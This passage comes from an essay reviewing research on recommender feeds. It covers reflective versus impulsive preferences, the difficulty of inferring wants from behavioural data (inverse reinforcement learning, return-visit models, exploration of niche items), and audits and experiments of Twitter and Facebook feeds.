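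### How well the finding holds up

Some of the experiment's results weaken the case that people use their phones more than they want to. At the start, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount. The limits participants set would have reduced use by 53 minutes a day if they had kept to them, but use fell by 22 minutes, mainly because people gave themselves extra time. About half of the time they saved went to other apps on the phone. Concentration improved among participants who received the bonus, but neither treatment had a detectable effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

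Participants may also have set limits they did not really want, since the surveys asked for their ideal screen time and encouraged them to set limits to match. Earlier work by Carrera and colleagues found that people sometimes accept such restrictions by mistake or to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept choosing limits for 12 weeks, and that those who set tighter limits also scored higher on other measures of wanting to cut down. In addition, 24% said they valued the bonus partly as an incentive to use their phones less, even if it meant a smaller payment. This is good evidence that the wish was genuine, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect, which Allcott and colleagues expect would have been smaller without the surveys' guidance.

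Time limits can even backfire. *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, from the newsletter Techno Sapiens, describes experiments in which people who chose a limit tended to spend more time than people without one, except when the limit was very low, such as 15 seconds of Pinterest during a five-minute task. In the last experiment, researchers randomly assigned some people to choose a limit of 10 to 40 seconds, and they spent less time than those with no limit. Allcott and colleagues found a clear reduction over 12 weeks of ordinary life, which a five-minute task represents poorly. But if people treat a generous limit as an allowance to use up, the limit they pick doesn't show precisely what they want either.

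The phone experiment took place before short videos spread across social media, and its participants were 34 years old on average. In *Just One More Clip* (2026), Renjie Bao, an economist at Princeton, studied a format closer to Ruth's, using the viewing records of 11,512 Americans who watched a drama serial with 80 one-minute episodes. The first episodes are free, and viewers unlock the rest with tokens, which are cheaper in bulk. An episode costs about 62 cents with the $4.99 pack and 37 cents with the $29.99 pack. Anyone planning to watch the whole serial would save money by buying the big pack, so Bao takes a small purchase as a sign that the viewer planned to watch only a little. By this measure, paying viewers watched 82% more than they intended. Bao's 2025 draft put the excess at 23 episodes and the overspending at $5.51.

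A cautious viewer might also buy a small pack to find out whether the serial is any good. Bao tests this by calculating what buyers would have saved if all of them had bought a $9.99 pack instead of a $4.99 one. Before episode 40, the bigger pack would have cost them money on average, which is consistent with caution. Between episodes 40 and 70, it would have saved them between 20 cents and $2.62, depending on the stage, and by then they knew the serial well. But only 254 observations come from those episodes. They are decent evidence that some viewers kept underestimating how much they would watch, but weaker evidence for the full 82%, since a viewer may also buy the small pack because she has only five dollars to spare that day.

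According to Bao, short clips are hard to resist because temptation covers only the next few minutes. Suppose that Ruth, looking back, values each minute of watching at −1, and that temptation makes each of the next ten minutes feel 3 better than it is. A one-minute clip then feels like −1 + 3 = +2, so she watches it, and the next clip feels like +2 again. A sixty-minute film feels like −60 + 30 = −30, so she goes to bed instead. The most recent estimate, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), is that temptation lasts 11.2 minutes on average. The estimate in the 2025 draft was 6.6 minutes, so the length seems to depend a good deal on the modelling.

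The viewers in Bao's model don't foresee any of this, so they never quit abruptly. In the simulations, the average user is 25 cents worse off for having used the service. That user would gain 18 cents from a compulsory five-minute break at each purchase, or 46 cents if the smallest pack were abolished.

### Is the reflective self the real one?

All of these losses depend on which self's preferences count. Kleinberg and colleagues openly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences and the impulsive self as something that gets in the way. Their formulas give no value to pleasure that only the impulsive self feels. This assumption can determine whether a session counts as a gain or a loss. In the nine-clip session, Ruth watched four clips after her reflective self had lost interest, which lowered her total by 4. If she enjoyed each of them even a little, and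 that enjoyment counted for 0.4 a clip, they would lower it by only 2.4, and the session would total +0.1 instead of −1.5.

The best argument for favoring what people want on reflection over what they want on impulse is that they take more into account when they reflect. Someone deciding in advance how late to watch videos can consider the alternatives, how tired she will be in the morning and her own impulse to keep watching. When she acts on that impulse, she responds only to the clip in front of her. People are also willing to pay to restrain such impulses, and it is hard to think of anyone who would pay to strengthen them.

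However, a plan can be wrong. The man who gives every documentary five stars and watches comedies each night may also put documentaries on his list for the weekend, but be happier ignoring it. Other people's opinions also influence plans. Nature Asia (2025) reports a study of Instagram users by Anderson and Wood, who found that many overestimate how addicted they are and suggest that news coverage calling frequent use an addiction may contribute to this. The label also seems to make users blame themselves and the platform more. Someone who has read that she is an addict may set a strict limit for that reason, and the limit would then reflect the news coverage as much as her own use.

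The model's reflective self also covers only part of what a person prefers on reflection. Allcott and colleagues take what people choose in advance as their standard, but people can calmly reconsider a plan and reject it. Ruth planned to stop after ten minutes, but on Sunday she may decide that the longer session did her good. Her plan and her later judgement conflict, though both are more considered than the urge to watch one more clip.

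Measures of well-being might show whether to trust people's plans or their behavior, but so far the evidence is too weak to settle the question. The people in the bonus group improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an overall index, mostly because they could concentrate better. People with limits reported that their screen time was closer to their ideal, but that measure assumes their stated ideal is the right standard. People who overuse a service may still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, and cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to those users.

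In March 2026, in the first social media addiction case to go to trial, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their services negligently and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues discuss the verdict in their 2026 paper and propose that a feature is addictive, rather than merely engaging, if users choosing in advance would rather not have it. Good films and autoplay both keep people watching, but perhaps only autoplay makes people want to restrict their own future viewing. The test relies on what people choose in advance, so it is only as good as the reasons for trusting those choices over the ones they make in the moment.

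A critic of click-driven feeds can rely on the weaker premise that both selves count for something. The tilt towards quick reactions that Lerman describes is strongest on services where people make many small choices. The impulsive self makes one of those choices every few seconds, while the reflective self may act once a day, by setting a limit or deleting the app. A designer who accepts only that premise would still give a limit that Ruth set in the morning more weight than any one clip she finished that night, though deciding how much more on her behalf could be called paternalistic.

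## Why more behavioural data does not settle what someone wants

Even a designer who agrees that Ruth's considered wishes should count for more than her late-night impulses may have only a log of clips to work from. A longer log improves predictions of her next choice, but it may not improve the estimate of what she wants. That depends on how her wants produce her choices, which the log doesn't record.

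*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023), whose authors include all three behind the two-selves model, named this difficulty. An inversion problem arises when a system predicts behaviour but its makers care about a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's judgement. They have to work backwards from the behaviour to the mental state, which requires a theory of how the state leads to the behaviour.

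### The pantry, the submarine and the radiologist

The paper's main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks itself. The maker sells it like any other appliance, so the company profits only if owners like it. The milk never runs out, and some of the unfamiliar foods it orders are delicious. But this owner can't resist Doritos and had kept the habit in check by buying a few small bags at a time. Because every bag gets eaten, the pantry orders larger bags, then more of them. Although it predicts the owner's eating very well, the owner ends up unsure whether it is worth having.

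A submarine crew using sonar sends out a pulse of sound and times the echo. To turn that time into a distance, the crew needs the speed of sound in the surrounding water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. If sound travels at 1,500 metres a second and the echo takes two seconds to return, the object is 1,500 metres away. A thousand more pulses would measure the two seconds more precisely, but the crew would still need the speed of sound to calculate the distance. Behavioural data need a similar conversion to show what someone wants, which is easy to overlook because a click already seems to have an obvious meaning.

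The problem also arises without temptation. Developers usually train software to read X-rays using radiologists' diagnoses, because they rarely have any other record of what was wrong with the patient. The software learns to predict what a radiologist will say, but hospitals want the radiologist's best judgement. Studies suggest that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. Random errors would mostly average out over enough X-rays. But if radiologists tend to miss the same faint shadow late in the day, the software would learn to miss it too, and training it on more of the same readings would only reinforce the error. As of 2023, Kleinberg et al. knew of no such software that allowed for fatigue, and developers typically didn't even record how many hours the radiologist had already worked.

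Baseball's rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires call strikes in a shorter, wider oval, and a program trained on their calls would learn the oval. This case is unusual because anyone could see the error and correct it from the rule book, whereas no written standard defines what Ruth wants.

Other kinds of data help. Clicking is usually more automatic than reading an article to the end, so a company could be suspicious of content that many people click but few finish. It could also survey a small group and apply the answers to similar people. If 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and 18-year-old athletes don't, the pantry can treat the same empty bag differently in the two households. Both remedies still depend on an assumption about people that the company can't confirm from the log, such as that slower actions reflect preferences better.

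### Three explanations for an empty bowl

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some claim of this kind is unavoidable. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out from behaviour what goal someone is pursuing. In their framework a reward, R, scores each action in each situation. A planner, p, turns the reward into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's foresight, laziness and bias. The behaviour, π, is a rule for what she does in every situation:

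p(R) = π

An observer who sees only π has one equation with two unknowns. Suppose that, for the party guest who empties a bowl of chips, refusing them has a reward of 0.

| How she decides | Reward for eating | What she does | What a kind host would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationally: she picks the best option | +1 | Eats | Refill the bowl |
| Impulsively: she eats whatever is in reach | −1 | Eats, and regrets it | Remove the bowl |
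| Perversely: she picks the worst option | −1 | Eats | Remove the bowl |

Watching the guest for longer would not tell the host what she wants. Suppose he moves the bowl of chips across the room and she stops eating. If she is rational, she didn't think the chips were worth the walk. If she is impulsive, she stopped because they were no longer within reach. If she is perverse, she stayed where she was because she would have enjoyed them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the ambiguity remains even if the observer knows what a person would do in every situation. Any reward fits the behaviour, because there is always a possible planner that ignores the reward and produces exactly that behaviour.

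Uncertainty about what someone wants could do a lot of damage. Regret, in the technical sense, is the gap between the best result available and the one the person gets. Drawing on earlier work, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever a system does on a person's behalf, the regret is at least half the maximum possible under at least one of the reward functions the system can't rule out.

People would dismiss the perverse guest because of what they already believe about human beings, and that belief isn't in a record of snacks.

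### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the facts, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward produces the guest's behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of her behaviour alone.

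Some empty explanations of a person's behaviour are hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. For example, we could assume that she always takes the action with the highest immediate score, then assign a score of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. This adds very little code to the description and fits her behaviour perfectly. It also treats everything she has done as what she wanted, which is the crudest form of the revealed-preference assumption.

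Reversing an explanation also barely lengthens the program. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner turns the rational guest who likes chips into the perverse guest who hates them. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether the guest likes or hates chips.

A realistic explanation is probably longer than any of these, because it has to include how strong each of her biases is and when it operates, though Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The results also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but they would have to know that explanation first.

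Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle what the guest wants, but an assumption about her can. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as wanting something and what counts as a mistake. Assuming that people rarely aim for the worst option rules out the explanation that she is perverse. Assuming that her complaint the next morning is better evidence than her behaviour at the bowl favours the explanation that she is impulsive. People rely on assumptions like these whenever they call a friend's behaviour irrational, and they often agree with one another. Asking the guest what she wants still requires such assumptions, because even the order of questions can change how people describe their values.

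The proof is less discouraging for engineers than it sounds, because it covers every logically possible planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that revealed preference is often a good enough approximation. The practical danger is a wrong assumption about how people's wants produce their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard assumptions before the inferred reward goes wrong. Even a correct assumption may leave several possible rewards, because, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) explains, a method can't distinguish two rewards that lead to the same behaviour under the model it assumes.

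### Inferring value from return visits

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta, 2024) presents a method based on the explicit assumption that content a person values keeps bringing her back over the long run, while the effect of content that merely tempts her soon wears off. Likes and watch time may help to describe the videos, but the method learns about the user only from when she visits and what she sees each time.

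It uses a temporal point process, which is a mathematical model of when events happen. In the type they chose, a Hawkes process, each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. Every visit adds two temporary boosts to the rate at which Ruth returns:

return rate = base rate + sum over past visits of (a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t))

Here t is the time since the visit. The numbers a₁ and a₂ are how many extra visits temptation and value are expected to trigger, and they depend on what she watched. The numbers b₁ and b₂ determine how fast each boost fades, and b₁ is larger. Suppose b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1, as in most of the researchers' simulations, and t is measured in days. An evening of axe clips has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and an evening of pottery lessons has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4.

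| Addition to her return rate | Axe clips | Pottery lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| After one day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| After two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Each evening directly triggers half an extra visit on average, so a simple count of visits would rate the evenings equally, but the timing of the visits distinguishes them. The software searches for the values that make Ruth's actual visiting times most probable, then ranks videos by how well they match the slow-fading part.

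Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough data this method recovers both parts, provided that people behave as the model describes, the two boosts fade at different speeds and the videos are varied enough. The videos shown on a visit also mustn't depend on when earlier visits happened, so a feed breaks this condition if it responds to a long absence by showing more enticing videos. The researchers tested the method on synthetic visits to a catalogue of 1,000 items. Recommending by estimated value reached the highest utility the set-up allowed, while recommending by engagement reached roughly half of that when temptation and value diverged even slightly. Since the model generated the visits, this is evidence that the estimation works, but not that people behave this way.

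Habit is the most obvious reason the assumption might fail. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggested that habits can fade slowly, and the method would count a slow-fading habit as value. Its estimates of what the user valued and what tempted her were badly wrong when the researchers set the two boosts to fade at the same speed. They acknowledge that they don't model long-term addiction and that people may keep returning while their goals go unmet. They generally expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement, because earlier studies found that people stay longer with services that are useful to them. That seems likely for a news site, but it is less convincing for an app that someone opens every time she waits for a lift.

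A user may stay away because they got what they wanted. If one video teaches Ruth to mend a dripping tap, she may have no reason to come back for months.

### Giving people a chance to find what they love

In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Omar Besbes, Yash Kanoria and Akshit Kumar assume instead that users always choose the best option they are shown, but that the system may never show them the best one overall.

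In the model, a recommender shows two items at each visit, and the user takes one or leaves. Leaving is worth 0 on average and a popular item is worth 1, with some random variation each time. A niche item is worth −1 to most people, but a few fans value it enough to bring the average over all users to 0. If one user in 1,000 is a fan, the item is worth 999 to her.

When a screen shows two popular items, users take one 84.5% of the time. Replacing one of them with a niche item raises that rate to almost 100% for the niche item's fans but lowers it to 75.5% for everyone else. If one user in 1,000 is a fan, a company that counts only whether people take something gains about 15.5 percentage points from that user and loses 9 from each of the other 999. It records the same click whether the fan is mildly pleased or overjoyed. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar prove that when fans are rare enough, showing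 only popular items maximises engagement.

Their alternative starts by showing one niche item and one popular item. It updates the estimated chance that the user is a fan after each choice and switches to two popular items if that chance falls below its starting point. A fan almost never passes over the niche item, so doing so once is nearly conclusive evidence that the user is not a fan, and the trial lasts 1.1 visits on average for an ordinary user. The result depends on how much the company values future visits. If each visit counts 1% less than the one before, the alternative reduces engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%. If only the current visit counts, it reduces engagement by 10.6% and raises average utility by 29.3%.

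The 53.4% is an average, and all of the gain goes to the fans, while everyone else loses a little during the trial. The figure also depends on treating utility as an amount that can be added up across people, which is a much stronger claim than the economist's ranking of outcomes. The lesson about exploration is more secure, because a trial that loses little can reveal a preference that would never have appeared in the existing log. A simpler policy, which doesn't require any of these values in advance, shows a mixture for a fixed number of visits and then sticks to whichever kind the user chose more often. In simulations, it also raised utility substantially with little loss of engagement when great finds were rare.

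A better match need not reduce engagement. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, includes a model in which more accurate recommendations move viewers from a popular default to the title that suits them best, and they watch more as a result. That model takes the improvement in accuracy as given, whereas Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar account for the engagement lost in finding out what each person likes.

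The paper's policy fails when people choose things they would rather not have chosen. If the niche item is gossip that Ruth can't resist and later regrets, she picks it every time and the software classifies her as a fan. The paper leaves such inconsistent preferences to future work.

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) allow for temptation by assuming that people give more weight to lasting value when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose a serious film scores 8 for value and 2 for temptation, and a silly one scores 3 and 9. If people choose with a weight of 0.3 on value and 0.7 on temptation, the silly film wins by 7.2 to 3.8. If they rate with those weights reversed, the serious one wins by 6.2 to 4.8. The gap between choices and ratings helps to separate the two qualities. The software should not necessarily recommend only serious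 films, because people may not get round to watching them. One of the three researchers rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, returned it unwatched after four months and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. The method did well in simulations and on a public set of film ratings, but it would misjudge someone who gives documentaries five stars and gets more out of comedies.

### Tests on live services

Several companies have tested related ideas on real users, but the results are better evidence of behaviour than of value. Return visits are hard to learn from. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes them as rare, delayed and only partly due to any one recommendation. Only about 4% of the occasional users in the study went on to sustained higher use. Several shallow signals switched between positive and negative predictors once the analysis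 accounted for how many items people had seen. Saving items and engaging deeply with varied content remained positive predictors.

Pinterest tested a ranking system trained on revisits from late April to late June 2025, with about 12 million users in each group. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), clicks on revisits rose by 0.95% to 1.42%, and the gain was larger over seven days than on the same day. The change evidently brought people back, but the test can't show whether they returned out of habit or because they found doing so valuable, since either would produce that result.

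*MTRec* (2025) tries to infer how satisfied users are, because a reader may click on a headline and then dislike the article. It calls this private satisfaction a "mental reward" and assumes that users act to maximise it over time. It reports that average viewing time rose by 7% in a seven-day test on a short-video service. But viewing time would also have risen if the clips had become harder to stop watching, so the increase, like the click, does not show whether users were satisfied.

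The video company Kuaishou added direct questions to its behavioural data. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small panel under some videos that asks whether the viewer is satisfied. The panel appears on about 0.5% of views and is clicked in fewer than 2% of those, so the company gets an answer from less than one view in 10,000. The researchers gave these answers their own section of the model so that the far more numerous clicks wouldn't outweigh them. In a seven-day test in two parts of the service, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and a seven-day measure of retention rose by about 0.04%.

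These gains are small, but they include some evidence from outside the behavioural log. That evidence is limited because the question concerns a single video and only a tiny, probably unusual minority answer it. Li and colleagues also defend the survey by noting that satisfied viewers engaged more than usual with the video and dissatisfied ones less. This eases the worry that people answer carelessly, but it can't establish whether to believe the answers or the behaviour when they conflict, as they do for the guest who empties the bowl and wishes she hadn't.

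A sharper test of the assumption about return visits would need evidence other than visits. A company could estimate each person's slow-fading attachment to its service, then offer everyone the kind of time limit that Allcott and colleagues used. If the people with the strongest attachment also set the tightest limits, much of what the method counts as value would probably be habit.

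## What experiments and audits of social media feeds have found

Outside researchers audit a feed by collecting the posts it selects and asking users about them, since they can't see the platform's own estimates of what users want. An audit can show that a feed gives people posts they would rather not see, but it usually can't establish whether those posts do lasting harm. To study harm, researchers have to run experiments in which they change some people's feeds, leave other people's alone and compare the two groups days or months later. Audits of Twitter and Facebook have found gaps between what the feeds show and what users say they want. Experiments have found smaller and less consistent effects, which seem to depend on what the researchers changed.

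### Twitter in February 2023

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter, now X, over about two weeks in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. This chronological feed uses people's choices of whom to follow without inferring anything else about them.

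Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in a single random order. For each one, they judged what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was about politics or a social issue, they also judged whether its author was hostile to the other political side. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

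| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations (SD) would make the algorithm's average tweet angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed, while a difference of 0.06 SD would make it more welcome than only about 52%. The algorithm's tweets also left readers slightly happier, by 0.12 SD, so the algorithm was choosing tweets that provoked emotion in general, not only unpleasant ones.

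Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the service with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. By that measure, users clearly preferred the algorithm, but when Milli and colleagues asked them, they said they preferred its choices only slightly and rated its political tweets lower than the chronological ones.

Earlier studies had found that emotional posts attract more engagement, but that could have been because people choose to follow angry accounts. This audit compared two feeds belonging to the same person, so that person's choice of accounts can't easily explain the difference. The comparison may even understate the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm also affects the chronological feed. People follow some accounts that the algorithm first showed to them, and users may learn to write the kind of tweet it promotes.

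The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users overall, and rating about twenty tweets one by one is unlike scrolling past them. The participants' politics may also have affected how hostile a tweet seemed. To check this, the researchers also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and its labels showed a similar pattern.

The reason for the gap is less certain. Milli and colleagues take it as support for the theory that algorithms exploit people's automatic reactions, but they didn't measure how quickly or carefully anyone clicked. The ratings also capture only stated preferences. Someone who tells a survey that she doesn't want infuriating news about her city council may decide, on reflection, that she ought to see it.

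### A feed built from people's own answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on the ratings. They gave each tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less hostility between political sides than the feed chosen by Twitter's algorithm.

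Nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Suppose the algorithm picks three tweets attacking Ruth's party and three attacking the other party, while her chronological feed has one of each. Ruth says no to all four attacks on her party, is indifferent to four dull tweets, and says yes to the remaining twelve, including all four attacks on the other party. The simulated feed draws ten of those twelve at random, so it contains no attacks on her party and an average of 3.3 on the other. Compared with the algorithm's feed, it has about three hostile tweets instead of six, but slightly more attacks on the other party.

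The simulated feed also showed readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. Although its tweets were less angry overall, its effect on how readers felt about either side did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's algorithm.

Breaking ties in favour of tweets that contain no attack instead greatly reduced hostile content in the real data, without giving people more tweets from their own side. Eight of the twelve tweets that Ruth approved contain no attack. Under this rule, all eight enter her feed and leave room for only two attacks. She still sees only tweets she said she wanted, so her feed is no worse by her own ratings. But the rule adds the researchers' judgement that hostility is bad, which her ratings didn't contain.

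These simulations drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm, while a platform could draw on far more. Ruth might have welcomed polite tweets from the other party if she had been given any to rate.

### Rushed choices and friends' posts

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested the theory about automatic reactions more directly. It started from research suggesting that people show more prejudice in snap decisions than in careful ones. If so, an algorithm that learns from snap decisions should favour users' own groups more than the users would on reflection, and this bias should be smaller when the algorithm learns from careful decisions.

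In their first laboratory experiment, 981 Americans chose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a stranger's recommendation, and the researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. They told about half the participants that they had only five minutes, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They told the others that they had fifteen minutes, which was plenty. Participants who weren't rushed chose films recommended by someone from their own group 1.4 percentage points more often than other films. For rushed participants, the gap was 3.1 points.

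The second experiment, with 753 white men, did not repeat this result. The gaps were 0.8 points without the rush and 0.5 points with it, and neither was statistically significant. Yet a recommender trained on the rushed choices from this experiment placed films recommended by the participant's own group 3.3 places above the others, compared with 1.9 places for one trained on the unhurried choices.

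A ranking can turn a small difference in choices into a large difference in position. Suppose twenty films differ only in who recommends them, and a model predicts that a man has a 13.5% chance of choosing each of ten films and a 13% chance of choosing each of the other ten. Sorting by probability puts the first ten above the rest, an average gap of ten places, although he is almost as likely to choose one film as another. A recommender would magnify a chance difference in its training data in the same way, so the second experiment is good evidence that ranking can amplify a small bias but weak evidence that rushing causes one.

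The team planned a larger test, registered as *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), with two experiments of 1,600 white men each. Rushed participants would have at most five minutes in one experiment and one minute in the other, because the researchers didn't know how short a limit would make people choose automatically. The registration, last updated in July 2025, gives no results.

Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook between March and October 2020. In video calls, 662 American users shared their screens and scrolled through the first 60 posts in News Feed, rating from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each post from a person. An assistant recorded each poster's apparent race. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, those from people of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher on average.

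That is a small shift in a list of 60, but News Feed didn't closely follow users' ratings of how much they wanted to see each post. A post rated one standard deviation higher appeared only 1.69 places higher. Sharing the user's race therefore raised a post about as much as a rating 0.7 standard deviations higher. The comparison covers only posts that had already reached the top of the feed, so users' preferences may have had more effect on which posts got that far.

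The researchers then examined People You May Know, the Facebook feature that suggests new friends. They recorded 60 suggestions for each of 436 participants and detected no preference for people of the user's own race. The audit in India, with about 200 participants, compared Hindus and Muslims. News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own religion 1.11 positions higher. The researchers again detected no bias in the friend suggestions, though the smaller sample makes that finding less precise.

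Agan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two features to the behaviour each learns from. News Feed learns from people's reactions to posts as they scroll, while the friend suggestions learn from their decisions about whom to befriend. In a separate survey, 300 people reported thinking more carefully about adding a suggested friend than about reacting to a post. The ratings in the audit also fit this explanation, because American participants wanted to see posts from their own racial group and from other groups about equally.

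For a smaller sample of 104 people, the researchers recorded the last ten posts each person had reacted to or commented on. People of the participant's own race had written 44.7% of the posts participants most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts in News Feed, and 59.9% of the posts they had reacted to or commented on. The feed therefore fell between participants' stated preferences and their behavior. Exposure bias probably accounts for part of the 59.9%, because Facebook had chosen which posts participants saw.

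There are other possible explanations. The two features differ in many ways besides the behaviour they learn from, and Agan and colleagues couldn't inspect either algorithm. Participants also rated posts by how much they wanted to see them but rated suggested friends by how familiar they were, so the two comparisons don't control for quite the same thing. People might also react more to close friends, who may more often share their race. The researchers found a similar gap when they excluded family members, but that doesn't rule out an effect from close friends who aren't relatives. Participants didn't seem to be hiding prejudice, since none of the 50 people asked what the study was about mentioned race.

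### Why politics gives the opposite result

Facebook's News Feed favoured people's own racial or religious group, and following their ratings would have shown them more of the other group. But on Twitter, following people's ratings would have shown them less of the other political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people prefer their own political side partly on purpose. Someone may be ashamed to learn that she skips posts by friends of another race, but see nothing wrong with avoiding posts by people whose politics she dislikes.

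Anger may widen the difference. The study of X users found that people tend to reply to posts they find disagreeable, so a feed that rewards replies will show them more of their opponents. People can therefore react automatically to an outsider's post by skipping it or by arguing with it, and these reactions push a feed in opposite directions. The theory that quick behaviour teaches algorithms unwanted biases could be right in both cases, but it isn't enough to predict which group a feed will favour.

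A feed based on people's stated wishes need not be one-sided. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, researchers interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 in October and December 2024. Each participant chose one of three fictional young people (a liberal activist, an undecided voter or a conservative) and arranged 15 real Facebook posts into an ideal feed for that person. The resulting feeds had a political mix similar to a feed ranked by total engagement, but their top posts came from more trustworthy sources.

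The participants were building a feed for someone else, which probably encouraged them to think about what people ought to see. Ruth might include a conservative newspaper in an undecided teenager's feed but skip it in her own. The result is therefore better evidence of what people consider a good feed than of what they would choose to read.

The study can't establish how common the gap between stated and revealed preferences is, because the researchers excluded four people who didn't have one. Their test for a gap was also easy to meet. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap if someone reacted to a low-quality type of post but gave that type one coin or none. An equal division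 would give each type 1.25 coins, so a person could meet the test while wanting nearly an equal share of that type.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

These studies compare feeds with what people say they want, but they are too short to detect lasting harm. Readers in the Twitter audit felt worse about the other political side just after reading political tweets the algorithm selected, but that feeling may have faded within hours.

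The largest early attempt to measure longer-term effects took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Academic researchers working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others, and showed a third group less from sources that shared their politics. The results, published in 2023, showed that these changes affected what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on affective polarization (hostility towards people who support another party). The chronological feed also lowered engagement. According to Milli and colleagues, the researchers measured the chronological feed's effects on attitudes between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

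Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects could cancel out. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that changed only one kind of content on X. In July and August 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. If a post expressed at least four of them, the extension treated it as polarizing.

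Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, some had these posts moved far down their feeds, and others had extra ones added. Each group had a comparison group whose feeds stayed the same. Moving the posts down made people 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and adding posts made them 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that changes of this size normally take three years or more in the United States.

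The estimates are uncertain: the data are consistent with effects from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for removing posts and from 0.17 to 4.79 degrees for adding them. Still, the changes went in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. And 74% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their feed, so few were likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants also reported about 5 points less anger, on a 100-point scale, when the extension hid polarizing posts and about 5 points more when it added them. These differences appeared in short surveys within the feed but not in the survey after the experiment.

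The researchers asked participants, who all had at least some politics in their feeds, to use X every day. Polarizing posts made up about 11% of what these participants saw, and removing most of those posts for a week made a small difference to how they felt about other people. Time on X, reposts and likes did not change significantly. The experiment did not test how X's own algorithm affects people compared with no algorithm.

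### A six-month test on three platforms

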